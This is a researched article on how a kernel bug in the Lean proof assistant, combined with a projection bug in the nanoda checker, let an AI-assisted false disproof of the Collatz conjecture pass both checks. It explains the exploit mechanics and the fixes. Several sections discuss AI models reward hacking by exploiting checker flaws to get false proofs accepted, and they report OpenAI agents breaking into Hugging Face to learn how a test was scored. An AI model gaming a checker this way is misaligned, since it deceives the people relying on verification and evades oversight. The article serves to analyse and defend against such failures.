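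Before a broader change, #14808, the kernel added the recursors it generated without rechecking them, on the assumption that its own code had produced them correctly. According to the Lean Language Reference, it now type-checks each recursor and checks that its computation rules preserve types. In the example above, the recursor's type would mention `L (E w) "cat"`, so this check should catch the mistake even without the one from #14577. A single omission in the rewriting code is therefore less likely to allow a false proof.

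### Testing the repair

Lean's results page for "nested-unused-param", the Arena test based on Kumar's declaration, shows that version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts the declaration in 39 milliseconds. The only other program that accepts it is `parse-only`. The repaired official kernel, nanoda and most of the other checkers reject it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows that by late November version 4.35.0 of the official kernel was rejecting both Kumar's declaration and Adjedj's.

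The test shows whether a checker inspects the arguments of a nested type. The malformed projection is just a convenient example of a bad argument, so passing is not evidence that a checker handles other aspects of nested types correctly.

### Why lean4lean had the same flaw

lean4lean also had the bug because Carneiro had ported its handling of inductive types from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs. lean4lean now rejects Kumar's declaration but still accepts Adjedj's.

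The close resemblance was deliberate. Carneiro eventually wants to prove that lean4lean follows the rules of Lean's type theory. Proving this about the official kernel would be harder because it is written in C++, whereas Lean can be used to prove facts about programs written in Lean. If the two programs perform the same steps in the same order, a proof about lean4lean is also good evidence about the official kernel. Until that proof is finished, the resemblance makes lean4lean a poor independent check on the official kernel.

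De Moura wrote that attempting to finish the verification of inductive types would have exposed the bug. The proof would have to show that whenever lean4lean accepts a declaration, the types of its constructors are well formed. For `E`, that would include showing that `b` has the type `Bool`. Carneiro would have looked for the step in the program that established this and found none, even if nobody had thought to test a phantom parameter.

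In October, de Moura expected lean4lean's verification to be complete within a few months. Con-leche already has a consistency proof, but one for lean4lean will still be useful because lean4lean's code is much closer to the official kernel's.

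## Why did a second, independent checker accept it too?

Nanoda accepted the false proof because it had a bug of its own, and the proof exploited both that bug and the one in Lean's kernel. Rechecking with nanoda is meant to make this difficult, because a false proof should have to get past two separately written programs. The extra check is fairly quick. In the late-November results on Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda rechecked all of Mathlib in 16 minutes.

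Kumar's file used a single malformed expression to get past both programs. The official kernel never checked the expression. Nanoda did, but the version from a week earlier wrongly accepted it as well formed.

### What a projection is

The expression was a projection, a term that extracts one field from a structure. These two structures have one field each:

```lean
structure Box : Type where
  number : Nat

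structure Sealed : Type where
  proof : False
```

`Box.mk 7` is a member of `Box` that contains 7, and extracting its field gives 7 back. Making a member of `Sealed` would take a proof of False, so nobody can make one, and declaring the type does no harm.

Lean stores a projection as the name of a structure, the position of a field (counting from 0) and the value that contains the field. The correct projection for getting the number out of the box is `Box.0 (Box.mk 7)`. But a metaprogram can also build `Sealed.0 (Box.mk 7)`, which names `Sealed` but supplies a value of `Box`.

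A checker that relies on the name looks up field 0 of `Sealed`, finds that the field has type False, and gives the whole expression that type. The value in the box is still 7, so the checker accepts the number 7 as a proof of False.

*Type Inference*, a chapter in Bailey's guide to Lean's type checking, describes another method, which starts from the value. The checker works out the value's type, reads the structure's name from that type, and looks up the field there. For `Sealed.0 (Box.mk 7)`, it would get the type `Nat`, which at least matches the contents of the box. The chapter gives simplified pseudocode, not nanoda's actual code. The pseudocode never compares the structure's name with the stored one, because the method works without the stored name. A programmer could easily leave the comparison out.

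Skipping the name check is safe only if the rest of the checker also ignores the stored name. Otherwise, one part of the checker may treat the expression as a number while another treats it as a proof of False. De Moura describes the nanoda bug as a failure to verify the name in a projection, but he doesn't explain how the proof used the bug to derive False.

Matching names are not enough either, because the value itself may be malformed. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-prop"* uses a structure called `Wrapper` that, like `Sealed`, has one field of type False. The test gives its constructor a proof of True instead and then extracts the field. The names match, so a checker that doesn't look inside the value will accept the result as a proof of False.

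### How one expression got past both programs

According to Lean's description of the test based on Kumar's file, the malformed expression was `C.0 (C.0 w)`, where `C` is a structure and `w` is a value of an unrelated structure, `W`. The inner projection treats `w` as a member of `C`, so a correct checker should reject the expression at that point.

Kumar's file passed this expression as an argument to a phantom parameter in a nested type, a position that the official kernel failed to check. Nanoda did check arguments in that position, but it didn't compare the names. Both programs therefore accepted the bad declaration and the rest of the proof of False.

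| Checker | Checks the hidden argument? | Compares the structure names? | Verdict on Kumar's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before the fix | No | Yes | Accepts |
| Nanoda before its fix | Yes | No | Accepts |
| Official kernel now | Yes | Yes | Rejects |
| Nanoda now | Yes | Yes | Rejects |

Each program had the check that the other lacked, so the choice of expression and its position both mattered. The official kernel would have accepted a piece of text in the hidden position, but nanoda would have rejected it. Moving the projection to an ordinary position might have got it past the old nanoda, but not past the official kernel.

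The Arena's results show that current nanoda does not accept the proof, though they don't distinguish between a rejection and a crash. By late November, nanoda was also rejecting every invalid projection in the Arena's tests.

### When nanoda's bug was fixed

Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and de Moura says it was fixed a week before Kiran Gopinathan reported the Lean bug on 28 July. That dates the fix to about 21 July, four days before Kumar posted the repository. "A week" may be approximate, but the fix came after the posting only if that figure is off by more than four days.

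An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore probably have rejected the proof on the day it appeared. Based on the dates, the AI could also have seen Chen's report.

Users could easily end up with an old copy of nanoda. Lean's instructions for Comparator told them to compile nanoda themselves, and a copy installed this way doesn't change until the user compiles a new one.

### Did the official kernel have the projection bug too?

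VulnCheck's advisory says the official kernel had two faults. It did not check the arguments to nested types, and it did not check that the structure named in a projection matched the value. If the advisory were right about the second fault, the official kernel and the second checker would have shared that bug.

The kernel's code contradicts this. In the Lean forum thread *Allowed Prop projections in kernel vs check*, Paul (2025) asked why the kernel rejected a certain projection. Another user, Jovan Gerbscheid, replied with the C++ function that computes a projection's type. This function finds the type of the value, reads the structure's name from that type, and stops with an error if the name differs from the one stored in the projection. It makes this comparison even in the quick mode that skips many of the kernel's other checks.

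Gerbscheid posted that code eight months before Kumar's repository appeared, but the July fix supports the same conclusion. VulnCheck lists versions before 4.32.2 as affected. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe only one fix, #14577, which makes the kernel type-check the arguments it had been dropping. If the type checker had ignored names in projections, it would have accepted `C.0 (C.0 w)` and the exploit would still have worked after the fix.

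VulnCheck's description is therefore wrong about the kernel in general. The kernel didn't check the name in this projection because it never examined the projection.

However, the kernel had a related weakness. When it compared two projections, it did not check whether they named the same structure, so it could treat `Sealed.0 b` and `Box.0 b` as the same expression. This is harmless if both projections are well formed, because `b` has only one type and the names must agree. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list the change that added the missing check, #14631, as hardening, not a soundness fix.

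The weakness may still have helped Kumar's proof. The kernel caches results and uses hashes to find them quickly when the same expression comes up again. If a malformed projection had the same hash as a well-formed one, and the comparison ignored the structure names, the kernel could have reused the well-formed projection's type for the malformed one. That would explain why the file padded two expressions until their hashes matched, but neither de Moura nor the release notes confirm that the exploit worked this way.

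The same release also strengthened the kernel's handling of nested types (#14621) and made the kernel check more of its own assumptions explicitly (#14632). The release notes do not connect either change with names in projections.

### How unrelated were the two bugs?

De Moura calls the two bugs unrelated, and he is right about their origins, since different people wrote the two programs and the missing checks were in different parts of them. Lean4lean's bug, by contrast, came from ported code.

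Someone can look for a bug in each checker and build a proof that uses both, so the double failure shouldn't be treated as a rare coincidence. If each checker wrongly accepted one in a thousand randomly chosen false proofs, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to a proof built to exploit both bugs.

The official kernel's bug made such a combination easier because the unchecked position could hold any expression the attacker chose. Nanoda only had to accept some ill-typed expression that the attacker could put there and use to derive False. Its own bug didn't have to involve nested types. The notes on 4.32.2 also warn that a proof could exploit the kernel's bug together with an unrelated one in an external checker.

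Separately written programs can also contain the same mistake. In August, Selsam reported a bug involving projections from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it has to stop people from extracting data from proofs. For example, 3 and 5 each give a proof that some natural number exists. Because Lean treats these proofs as equal, anyone who could extract the number from each could prove that 3 = 5.

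To enforce this restriction, the kernel must detect whether a value is a proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the kernel's test for this could fail when it couldn't fully simplify a type. The kernel then treated the value as ordinary data and skipped the restriction. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The release fixed a separate bug in how the kernel cached comparisons, and nanoda caught both exploits an OpenAI agent had built for that bug.

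### Why Comparator did not help

Lean's manual calls Comparator the "gold standard" for checking possibly malicious proofs, but most of the tool's protections are against kinds of cheating that Kumar's proof didn't need.

The proof of False could be used to prove the negation of the Collatz conjecture exactly as written, so comparing the submitted statement with the trusted one would reveal nothing wrong. The check for forbidden axioms would also find nothing, because the proof used none. The sandbox didn't help because the exploit worked by giving the kernel a bad declaration, which Comparator exported as data and passed to the official kernel.

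If the user had switched nanoda on, the result would have depended on whether their copy had the July fix. With nanoda on, Comparator's guarantee required at least one of the two kernels to be correct, and with an older nanoda neither was. The notes on 4.33.0 describe Comparator users as exposed unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda, but nanoda would have protected them from Kumar's proof only if it had the fix. The notes on 4.32.2 therefore urged anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

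De Moura reported on 1 August that Lean's developers had since changed comparator.live, the online version of Comparator, to run nanoda by default and were tracking new versions of nanoda daily. They wanted fixes to reach both Comparator and lean-eval, a benchmark of Lean problems, soon after Bailey's project released them. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, submissions to the benchmark go through both Comparator and nanoda.

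Running nanoda by default would not have stopped Kumar's proof if the copy was a week old. If comparator.live had also updated nanoda daily, it would probably have had the fix by about 22 July, three days before the posting.

The new default also protects against other bugs. Version 4.33.0 fixed another soundness bug in the official kernel, #14613, which could let a false proof through Comparator because the kernel failed to recognise some types as propositions. Selsam's AI search found this bug among others, and nanoda caught it.

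The change to comparator.live didn't update local copies of Comparator, so people running those still had to turn on nanoda and keep it up to date themselves.

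## What part did AI play?

De Moura describes Kumar's disproof as "produced with AI assistance". The name of the model, the prompts and how Kumar and the AI divided the work are not public.

Other early accounts don't mention the AI's part. According to the notes on version 4.32.2 in The Lean Language Reference, Kumar discovered the bug. Six days earlier, the notes to version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026) had credited a different kernel bug to Patrick Hulin "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol". The difference is weak evidence that Kumar worked without a model, because Lean's developers dated the later notes 28 July, the day they received the bug report, and may not have known about the AI yet. Paulson, writing on 30 July, also named only Kumar, and he was still relying on rumour for the cause of the bug.

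The disproof required a person or a model to notice that the kernel skipped the arguments to phantom parameters, turn that gap into a proof of False, find a bad expression that nanoda would also accept, and attach the Collatz statement. "AI assistance" could describe a model that only wrote Lean code to Kumar's design, or one that did all of this after a single prompt.

Kumar's proof exploited the same nanoda bug that Jeremy Chen had just reported. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. What the model had read would hardly matter if Kumar had picked the malformed projection himself, so the model probably found the expression that nanoda wrongly accepted, or at least suggested it. This inference is weak because it rests on one paraphrased sentence, and it doesn't show who found the bug in the official kernel.

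### A shortcut to a Collatz proof

Suppose Kumar gave a model the Collatz conjecture and told it to keep working until Lean accepted a proof or a disproof. The model would try an argument, get an error message, and try again. It might not be able to settle the conjecture, but Lean's checker is a program whose source code is online, and a model that is good at reading code might find a bug there first. Using that bug to get a false proof accepted would be an example of what researchers call reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing the task.

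People who work with Lean had expected something like this. In a forum discussion of how to judge claimed proofs, Rute (2025) warned that an AI might exploit quirks of Lean to make an invalid proof look believable. A crude way to do this is to add contradictory assumptions before the theorem, such as that a number is both less than 5 and greater than 5, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. A more sophisticated way, Rute wrote, is to exploit a true soundness bug. He added that such cheating had been rare so far.

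It may have become less rare. Max, who takes the pessimistic side in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, argues that AI companies are bound to train models on Lean because it checks proofs automatically, and that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat. He also points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. A model that does this would presumably also look for a flaw in a proof checker.

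The main problem with this account is that the proof also passed nanoda. A model rewarded only for passing Lean's check could have put almost any nonsense in the hidden position. Finding an expression that also passed nanoda took extra work that would have earned no reward unless nanoda was part of the test.

The model may well have devised the exploit itself. Kumar knew that a serious claim would need a second checker, and he could have told the model to satisfy both. The model might then have found the kernel bug, tried a first exploit that nanoda rejected, and kept substituting expressions until one passed. The result would look just like a proof that a person had carefully designed for two checkers. That the proof passes both is good evidence that someone or something aimed at both, but it doesn't show whether Kumar or the model designed it.

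If the shortcut account is right, Kumar probably asked the model to disprove the conjecture or left open whether to prove or disprove it. The bug allowed a proof of False, which yields the conjecture as easily as its negation, so a model told to prove the conjecture would presumably have used the bug to do so.

The account has become a popular moral for the episode. In November, Xena described the sceptical view that a Lean check means little because Lean has had a soundness bug and AIs will reward hack. Both premises are fair, but this bug is a poor example of reward hacking because nobody has shown that it was found that way.

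### A search for a bug, with Collatz as the display

Kumar may instead have looked for a soundness bug with a model's help, and then picked the Collatz conjecture because a famous problem would get attention. The most direct support comes from Max, who writes in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the rollout of his company.

Max doesn't explain how he knows this, and "found" could describe a bug that a model turned up while Kumar supervised. The official notes are also ambiguous. According to The Lean Language Reference, Kumar "demonstrated" that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in an external checker. The word suggests he did this deliberately, but the developers were describing what the repository achieved, and their wording may not reflect anything Kumar told them about how he made it.

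His background fits, though. Few people had spent as long thinking about how a proof checker can go wrong, and searching the kernel for flaws would have been a natural project for him. He would also have had some idea of where to look. Thomas, who takes the optimistic side of the wager, describes inductive types as a vulnerable part of Lean and says nested ones are among the last parts of lean4lean still to be formalised. An expert could have directed a model to that code and greatly narrowed its search.

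Other people have worked in this order. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm's researchers found a fault in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review procedure. They then chose Fermat's Last Theorem as a joke about Anthropic's 13-million-line proof, and published a very short Lean "proof" of it in September.

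Lean has a logical definition of each function, which it uses in proofs, and it can also compile the function into fast machine code that should give the same answers. The fault was in a function that extracts a slice from a piece of text. When the researchers asked for a one-byte slice at an astronomically large position, the logical definition correctly gave an empty text, because nothing is there, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Lean allows an author to rely on compiled code inside a proof, so the researchers could prove both that the slice was empty and that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction.

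This was a much weaker exploit than Kumar's. It left the kernel's rules intact, and it showed up in the axiom list because relying on compiled code adds an axiom. Kumar's proof added none. But both exploits derive a contradiction and use it to prove a famous statement that has nothing to do with it.

That shape doesn't show how Kumar's proof came about, because any theorem derived from False has it, whether a person started from the bug or a model resorted to it after failing at number theory. The padding that VulnCheck reported, which made two expressions' hashes match, doesn't show this either. It required a close reading of how the kernel caches its results, and either Kumar or a strong model could have done that.

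The two accounts could also overlap. Kumar could have asked a model for a disproof of Collatz that would pass both checkers, expecting it to cheat. The model would then have been reward hacking, and Kumar would have been using that to search for a bug. This would explain Max's remark, the proof's fit to nanoda, and Kumar's uncertainty about what the model had read, but so would a plain search for a bug if Kumar left the details to the model.

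It seems more likely than not that Kumar was deliberately looking for a soundness bug. The evidence for this is Max's remark and Kumar's expertise, not anything in the proof. A statement from Kumar or a transcript of the session could easily overturn this conclusion.

### Whether the model used the nanoda report

Kumar couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. This possibility is compatible with everything above and concerns only where the nanoda half of the exploit came from. Even if the model copied the projection trick, someone still had to discover the missing check in Lean's kernel.

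For this hypothesis to hold, the model would almost certainly have needed internet access. Companies usually collect a language model's training text months before releasing it, and Bailey's project fixed the nanoda bug only days before Kumar's posting. A model with internet access could have come across the report by searching the web or by downloading nanoda's code along with its recent history. It isn't known whether Kumar's model could do either.

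If the fix was online, it would have been as useful as the report. Security researchers often compare a program before and after a repair because the added lines show what was missing. Here, the added lines would have compared the structure named in a projection with the type of the value, and anyone who read them would have known how to fool an older copy of the program.

The age of the nanoda copy is some evidence against this. If the aim was to show that two checkers could fail together, it would have been odd to rely on a bug that Bailey's project had just fixed, since an updated copy would reject the proof. It seems more likely that Kumar or the model was testing against a local copy and didn't know about the fix. A model might have read Chen's report before the bug was fixed, but de Moura doesn't say how much time passed between the report and the fix.

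So it seems slightly more likely that Kumar's model and Chen found the same fault independently, at nearly the same time.

### Why both discoveries came in July

How surprising such a coincidence is depends on how long people had been able to find the bug. If two people each found it at a random moment in the same year, the chance that they did so within a week of each other would be about 4%. If neither could have found it without a new model, and both found it at random moments in the two months after the model's release, the chance would be about 22%. These periods are invented for illustration, but they show how a shared cause can make a coincidence much less surprising.

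According to de Moura, Breitner hypothesized that the discoveries came close together because models strong enough to find the bug had become available. This would explain the timing without any leak from Chen's report to Kumar's model. But it assumes that a strong model also helped Chen, or at least someone in the chain leading to his report, and de Moura doesn't say how Chen found the bug.

An experiment from early 2026 gives a rough idea of what somewhat older models could do. Tristan Stérin used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in several proof checkers. In about 72 hours, the agents found seven such proofs in Rocq (formerly called Coq), two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in the official Lean kernel.

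Stérin's agents had found two soundness bugs in nanoda months before July, so Breitner's threshold can't simply be the point at which AI became able to break nanoda. The projection bug might have been harder to find than those two, or it might have been no harder and the agents happened not to look there.

The official kernel fits Breitner's suggestion better. Stérin's agents found nothing in it, and by late July two people working with AI had each found a bug. Kumar's bug was probably there all along, since version 4.28.0, four releases before the July versions, already accepts his malformed declaration. Lean4lean had inherited the same flaw, so Stérin's agents could have found it in either program. The one proof of False they got from lean4lean presumably used a different flaw, because otherwise it would have worked on the official kernel too.

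Still, failing for 72 hours is weak evidence that a model was incapable of succeeding. Stérin's agents might have succeeded with another week, or with a hint to concentrate on nested types. Kumar was in a position to give his model such a hint. He could therefore have succeeded where they failed because of a better model, better guidance or better luck, and we can't separate these explanations without knowing which model he used.

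Hulin's bug is clearer evidence, because we know which model helped find it. By 22 July, when Lean's developers released the fix, at least one model could help a person find a soundness bug in the kernel that Stérin's agents had failed to break.

Unlike Kumar's bug, Hulin's needed hostile code running in the kernel's own process. Lean's developers wrote that such code could already get bad proofs accepted in "other, blunter, ways".

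Kumar's exploit worked even through Comparator, where the kernel receives only exported data. An attacker who can supply only inert data has far fewer options than one whose program shares memory with the checker. The expression also had to work with nanoda. Hulin's case therefore shows that an AI model in July 2026 could help find a flaw in the kernel, but not that it could have built Kumar's proof, especially without human help.

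Later discoveries are consistent with Breitner's hypothesis. An OpenAI-assisted audit found more kernel bugs within days of Kumar's posting, and a model made the Trail of Bits discovery without being asked to attack Lean's logic. By October, de Moura was writing that AI agents were "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel.

But these finds came after the false disproof had drawn attention to the kernel, and people find more bugs when they look harder. It can also be hard to tell afterward whether a bug came from a deliberate search or from cheating. Max writes in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* that he doesn't know whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it reported on purpose, or whether some surfaced while its models were reward hacking.

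Attention might also explain part of the July cluster. The Jacobian counterexample of 20 July showed how much notice an AI-assisted disproof could attract, and two days later the notes on Hulin's bug made it public that Lean's kernel was fallible. Either could have encouraged Kumar to post when he did. They are less likely to have prompted him to start the work, since he would then have had only three to five days to find two bugs and combine them, though that is possible with a strong enough model.

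## How was the flaw exposed, and how did Kumar respond?

Kumar posted his repository on 25 July 2026. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, another researcher in formal verification, reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers as issue #14576. According to de Moura, they pushed a fix one hour later. They released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2, and de Moura published his postmortem on 1 August.

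Gopinathan had found a fault in Lean before. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from earlier in 2026, describes how Gopinathan fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib, running it on huge numbers of strange inputs to see what would break. This exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A buffer overflow is an error in which a program runs past the end of the memory set aside for some data. That bug threatened verified programs when they run, whereas the one in Kumar's repository threatened the proofs themselves.

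### Signs that something was wrong

Max, the pessimist in the wager over Lean's reliability, writes that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. He doesn't name the reviewers, but the claim is plausible because the file had to build a data type with a metaprogram and send it straight to the kernel to exploit the bug. A proof about halving and tripling numbers has no obvious need to do that.

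Thomas, Max's opponent, describes two simple ways to expose the bad declaration. Writing it out as ordinary Lean source code makes the elaborator report an error. Displaying it in Lean's editor and trying to interact with it also produces an error.

From these signs, a reader could have seen that the file was doing something odd, but not that the kernel had made an error. Plenty of legitimate Lean code uses metaprograms, and the editor has bugs too. A sceptic could have doubted the disproof on Saturday afternoon without knowing which part of Lean was at fault.

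### Why a proof of False was enough

Programmers often track down a bug by deleting every part of an example that isn't needed to trigger it. The cause is in what remains. In Kumar's file, everything about Collatz could be deleted without making the bug disappear.

Lean's definition of "not" helps to show why that settled the matter. In Lean, "not P" means "P implies False", so a disproof of the Collatz conjecture can take the form of a function that turns any proof of the conjecture into a proof of False. A genuine disproof would have to use its input. It would start from the assumption that every positive integer reaches 1 and derive a contradiction from it, using facts about the Collatz rule. A disproof built on a proof of False can ignore the input altogether:

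```lean
theorem disproof : Collatz → False :=
  fun _ => boom
```

The underscore marks an input that the function never uses. `boom` is itself a proof of False, so neither the assumption about Collatz nor the surrounding theorem is needed.

The disproof was worthless whether the fault lay in the checker or in Lean's logic, so people could dismiss it without studying the Collatz conjecture.

Without the reduction to a proof of False, readers would have had to check the repository's mathematics for a wrong step. With a long argument, that can take specialists weeks, and failing to find a mistake would have proved little. Non-specialists can tell that a proof of False signals a flaw, since everyone agrees in advance that False has no proof.

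The small version was also much more useful to the people who had to repair the kernel. Lean's regression test for the bug, which credits Gopinathan with the report and Kumar with the original source, is a file of about 1,100 lines and 59 kilobytes. That is short enough for a developer to trace how the kernel processes it and see where the kernel stops checking.

Kumar's theorem had no support apart from the kernel bug. Gopinathan got the proof of False by cutting down Kumar's own file, and the repaired kernel rejects the malformed declaration it relied on. The proof of False alone would not have shown this, because a kernel that accepts False may still have accepted many correct theorems for good reasons, and the bug did not make the rest of Lean's mathematics false.

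### The fix and the release

The fix, #14577, made the kernel check the arguments it had been dropping. Its number comes right after that of Gopinathan's report on GitHub, which hosts Lean's code and numbers bug reports and proposed changes in a single sequence. Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before the developers merged it.

Most of the three days between Kumar's posting and the repair passed before the developers had a usable report. Once they had one, writing the fix took an hour. It isn't clear how long Gopinathan spent on the reduction, or whether anyone at the Lean FRO had started looking into the repository over the weekend.

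Lean 4.32.2 was the second emergency release in a week, after the 22 July release for Hulin's bug. In the Lean Language Reference, the developers credited Kumar with discovering the bug and Gopinathan with reporting it. They also promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers.

News of the false disproof spread faster than the explanation. De Moura mentions discussion on X, LinkedIn, Mastodon and Zulip, the chat service where Lean users talk. The explanation, that the fault lay in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, was already in the release notes of 28 July, but Paulson was still passing it on as a rumour two days later.

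### What Kumar found, and when

The published accounts of how Kumar came by the bug differ mainly in what came first.

Gigazine, a Japanese news site, reported that Kumar was investigating the disproof when he found that Lean would accept a proof of False. By that account, he had an apparent disproof before he learned what was wrong with it. Max's remark that Kumar "cheekily" used the bug in launching his company suggests that he knew about the bug first. The release notes are consistent with either order, since Kumar could have found the bug by looking for one or by wondering why Lean had accepted an impossible proof.

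The difference affects how to judge Kumar. If Gigazine is right, he may have begun with a disproof he wanted to test, which counts against the view that he set out to break Lean. It would still be unclear whether he knew about the bug when he posted, which matters because knowingly publishing an exploit is different from publishing an odd result in the hope that others will explain it.

De Moura's chronology credits the short proof of False to Gopinathan. If Kumar had already seen Lean accept False, he either didn't publish a short example or published one that was harder to use. Neither would be strange, since someone who has just found that a checker will accept anything doesn't need a short proof to be convinced.

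Other people's accounts quote Kumar very little. De Moura relays only Kumar's belief that the overlap with the nanoda report was a coincidence. Gigazine and Max give different orders of events, and there is no good way to choose between them without a dated account from Kumar himself.

### Sequent

Kumar is the chief technology officer of Sequent, a London start-up that uses mathematical proof to show that software follows its safety rules. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reported on 25 November that Sequent had raised $2.2 million in its first funding round. Frachtis and Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, jointly led the round.

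The company grew out of a software bug. Its chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads Vyper, a programming language for the Ethereum blockchain. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into Vyper's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects. Kumar then offered to help prove the compiler correct.

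Sequent's product, Alan, combines an AI with a proof checker that contains no AI. An engineer states a rule in plain language, such as that no user can withdraw more than their balance. The AI searches for a proof that the code always obeys the rule, and the checker accepts or rejects each step. Curve has since become Sequent's first paying customer. For one type of Curve pool, Alan has proved a cap on how much any single user can take out of other people's deposits.

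Dina says the checker is HOL4, whereas Max says the company uses Candle, and neither of these is Lean. Dina and Max may both be right, because Kumar and his colleagues used HOL4 to prove Candle correct, and a company could develop proofs in one and recheck them in the other.

This gives Kumar a fairly obvious commercial reason to publicise the bug. Sequent's customers have to believe that an AI can't get a false proof past the checker, and the false disproof of Collatz is an example of one doing so. It also helped advertise the importance of choosing a checker carefully. But a commercial reason for publishing the exploit isn't evidence that he went looking for it for that reason. He could have found it by accident and then seen its value.

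His earlier work also fits both versions. According to Dina, Kumar studied at Google DeepMind how AI systems find shortcuts that satisfy the letter of a rule but not its purpose. He would have been quick to suspect a shortcut if a model had produced a disproof of Collatz, and he would also have known how to set a model up to find one.

### Three days in public

Security researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the developers privately and give them time to fix it before publishing an exploit, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A working exploit was online in Kumar's repository about three days before Gopinathan's report, and de Moura's chronology lists no earlier warning to the developers.

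During those days, anyone who understood the file could have kept its proof of False and replaced the Collatz statement with something else. A real attacker could have done more harm with a dull claim about software than with a famous conjecture, which experts would examine closely. For example, a contractor might have promised a Lean proof that nobody could overdraw an account in a payment system. The contractor could then have used the exploit to deliver an accepted proof for a system without that protection, and the client might not have found out until after losing money.

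The practical risk was probably small. The client would have had to accept an untrusted person's proof without reading the code, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would probably have rejected it. De Moura doesn't mention any use of the exploit beyond the false disproof.

He doesn't criticise Kumar for publishing it, either. His only complaint about the public reaction is with people who wanted to restrict metaprograms. Paulson opens his post as though Kumar had really disproved the conjecture, then says he isn't writing to gloat, since his own proof assistant, Isabelle, has had soundness bugs too. None of these accounts uses language much harsher than Max's "cheekily".

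There is a decent case for what Kumar did. The claim was so improbable that it gave people reason to look for the trick, and the proof showed that a single proof could get past both Lean and its main external checker, which a report on the kernel alone would not have shown. Within a week, Lean's developers had searched the kernel for more bugs with OpenAI's help and switched nanoda on by default in the online version of Comparator.

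But Kumar could have achieved nearly all of this by reporting the flaw privately first. The developers took only an hour to fix it, so he could have sent them the exploit on Saturday and posted the disproof a few days later, with the same famous conjecture and the same two checkers. If he knew the disproof relied on a flaw, publishing first gained him little beyond surprise and left people who check untrusted proofs exposed for longer than necessary. If he didn't know, he had nothing to report privately, and posting the file was a reasonable way to get help.

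### A score of 6.8

VulnCheck's advisory treats the bug as an ordinary security flaw. It credits Gopinathan (under the username kiranandcode), Kumar, de Moura and Jonathan Brossard of MOABI, but doesn't explain what each contributed. It lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 and the first test version of 4.33.0 as affected.

The severity score of 6.8 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10 on which "medium" ends at 6.9. The score combines answers to a fixed set of questions:

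| Question | VulnCheck's answer |
|---|---|
| Where must the attack run? | On the victim's own machine |
| How complex is it? | Low complexity, with no special conditions |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None |
| What must the victim do? | Something routine, such as building a project |
| Can it expose private data? | No |
| Can it corrupt data or results? | Yes, seriously |
| Can it stop the system working? | No |

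The pattern suits a bug in a proof checker. The exploit makes the checker's answer worthless without stealing anything or crashing the computer, and that answer is the only reason to run the checker.

The first answer is the most debatable. VulnCheck says an attacker has to run a metaprogram inside the victim's Lean process. That is one way to use the bug, but the regression test shows another. The test is a plain data file with no metaprogram in it, and version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts it. The attacker may need a metaprogram to produce the file, but can run that metaprogram anywhere.

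This is why the bug worked even through Comparator. It also means a website that checks strangers' proofs could have received the exploit over the internet. The scoring system rates network attacks as more severe than local ones, other things being equal, so 6.8 is probably too low for such a website.

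## What did specialists conclude, and where do they disagree?

Specialists soon agreed that Kumar's disproof was worthless and that Lean's kernel was at fault. They still disagree about what to do. Paulson thinks the kernel does too much and that a second checker adds little. De Moura defends both the kernel and the second checker, though he doesn't expect problems like this to stop. A security notice that Openwall (2026) carried on 2 August quotes him as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

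### How much should the kernel do?

Paulson objects that Lean's kernel provides inductive types, including nested ones, as a basic rule of the logic. He takes the complaint from Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1919 that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". In Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants, programmers derive inductive types from a few simpler rules, and the kernel checks every step. A mistake in the derivation produces an error message, whereas a mistake in the kernel's own rules can allow a proof of False. Paulson adds that several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from another built-in feature, pattern matching in recursive functions.

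The even numbers are a small example of what the toil involves. In Lean, a user can declare them with two constructors, one saying that 0 is even and the other that n + 2 is even whenever n is. Someone working from set theory instead defines an operation on sets of numbers:

F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ S}

This operation is monotone, meaning that adding members to S never removes any from F(S). Every monotone operation has a least fixed point, by a general theorem. This is the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. Here that set is the even numbers, and it equals the intersection of all sets S for which F(S) ⊆ S. Induction follows from this. If a property holds for 0, and for n + 2 whenever it holds for n, then the set of numbers with that property is one of the sets in the intersection, so it contains every even number.

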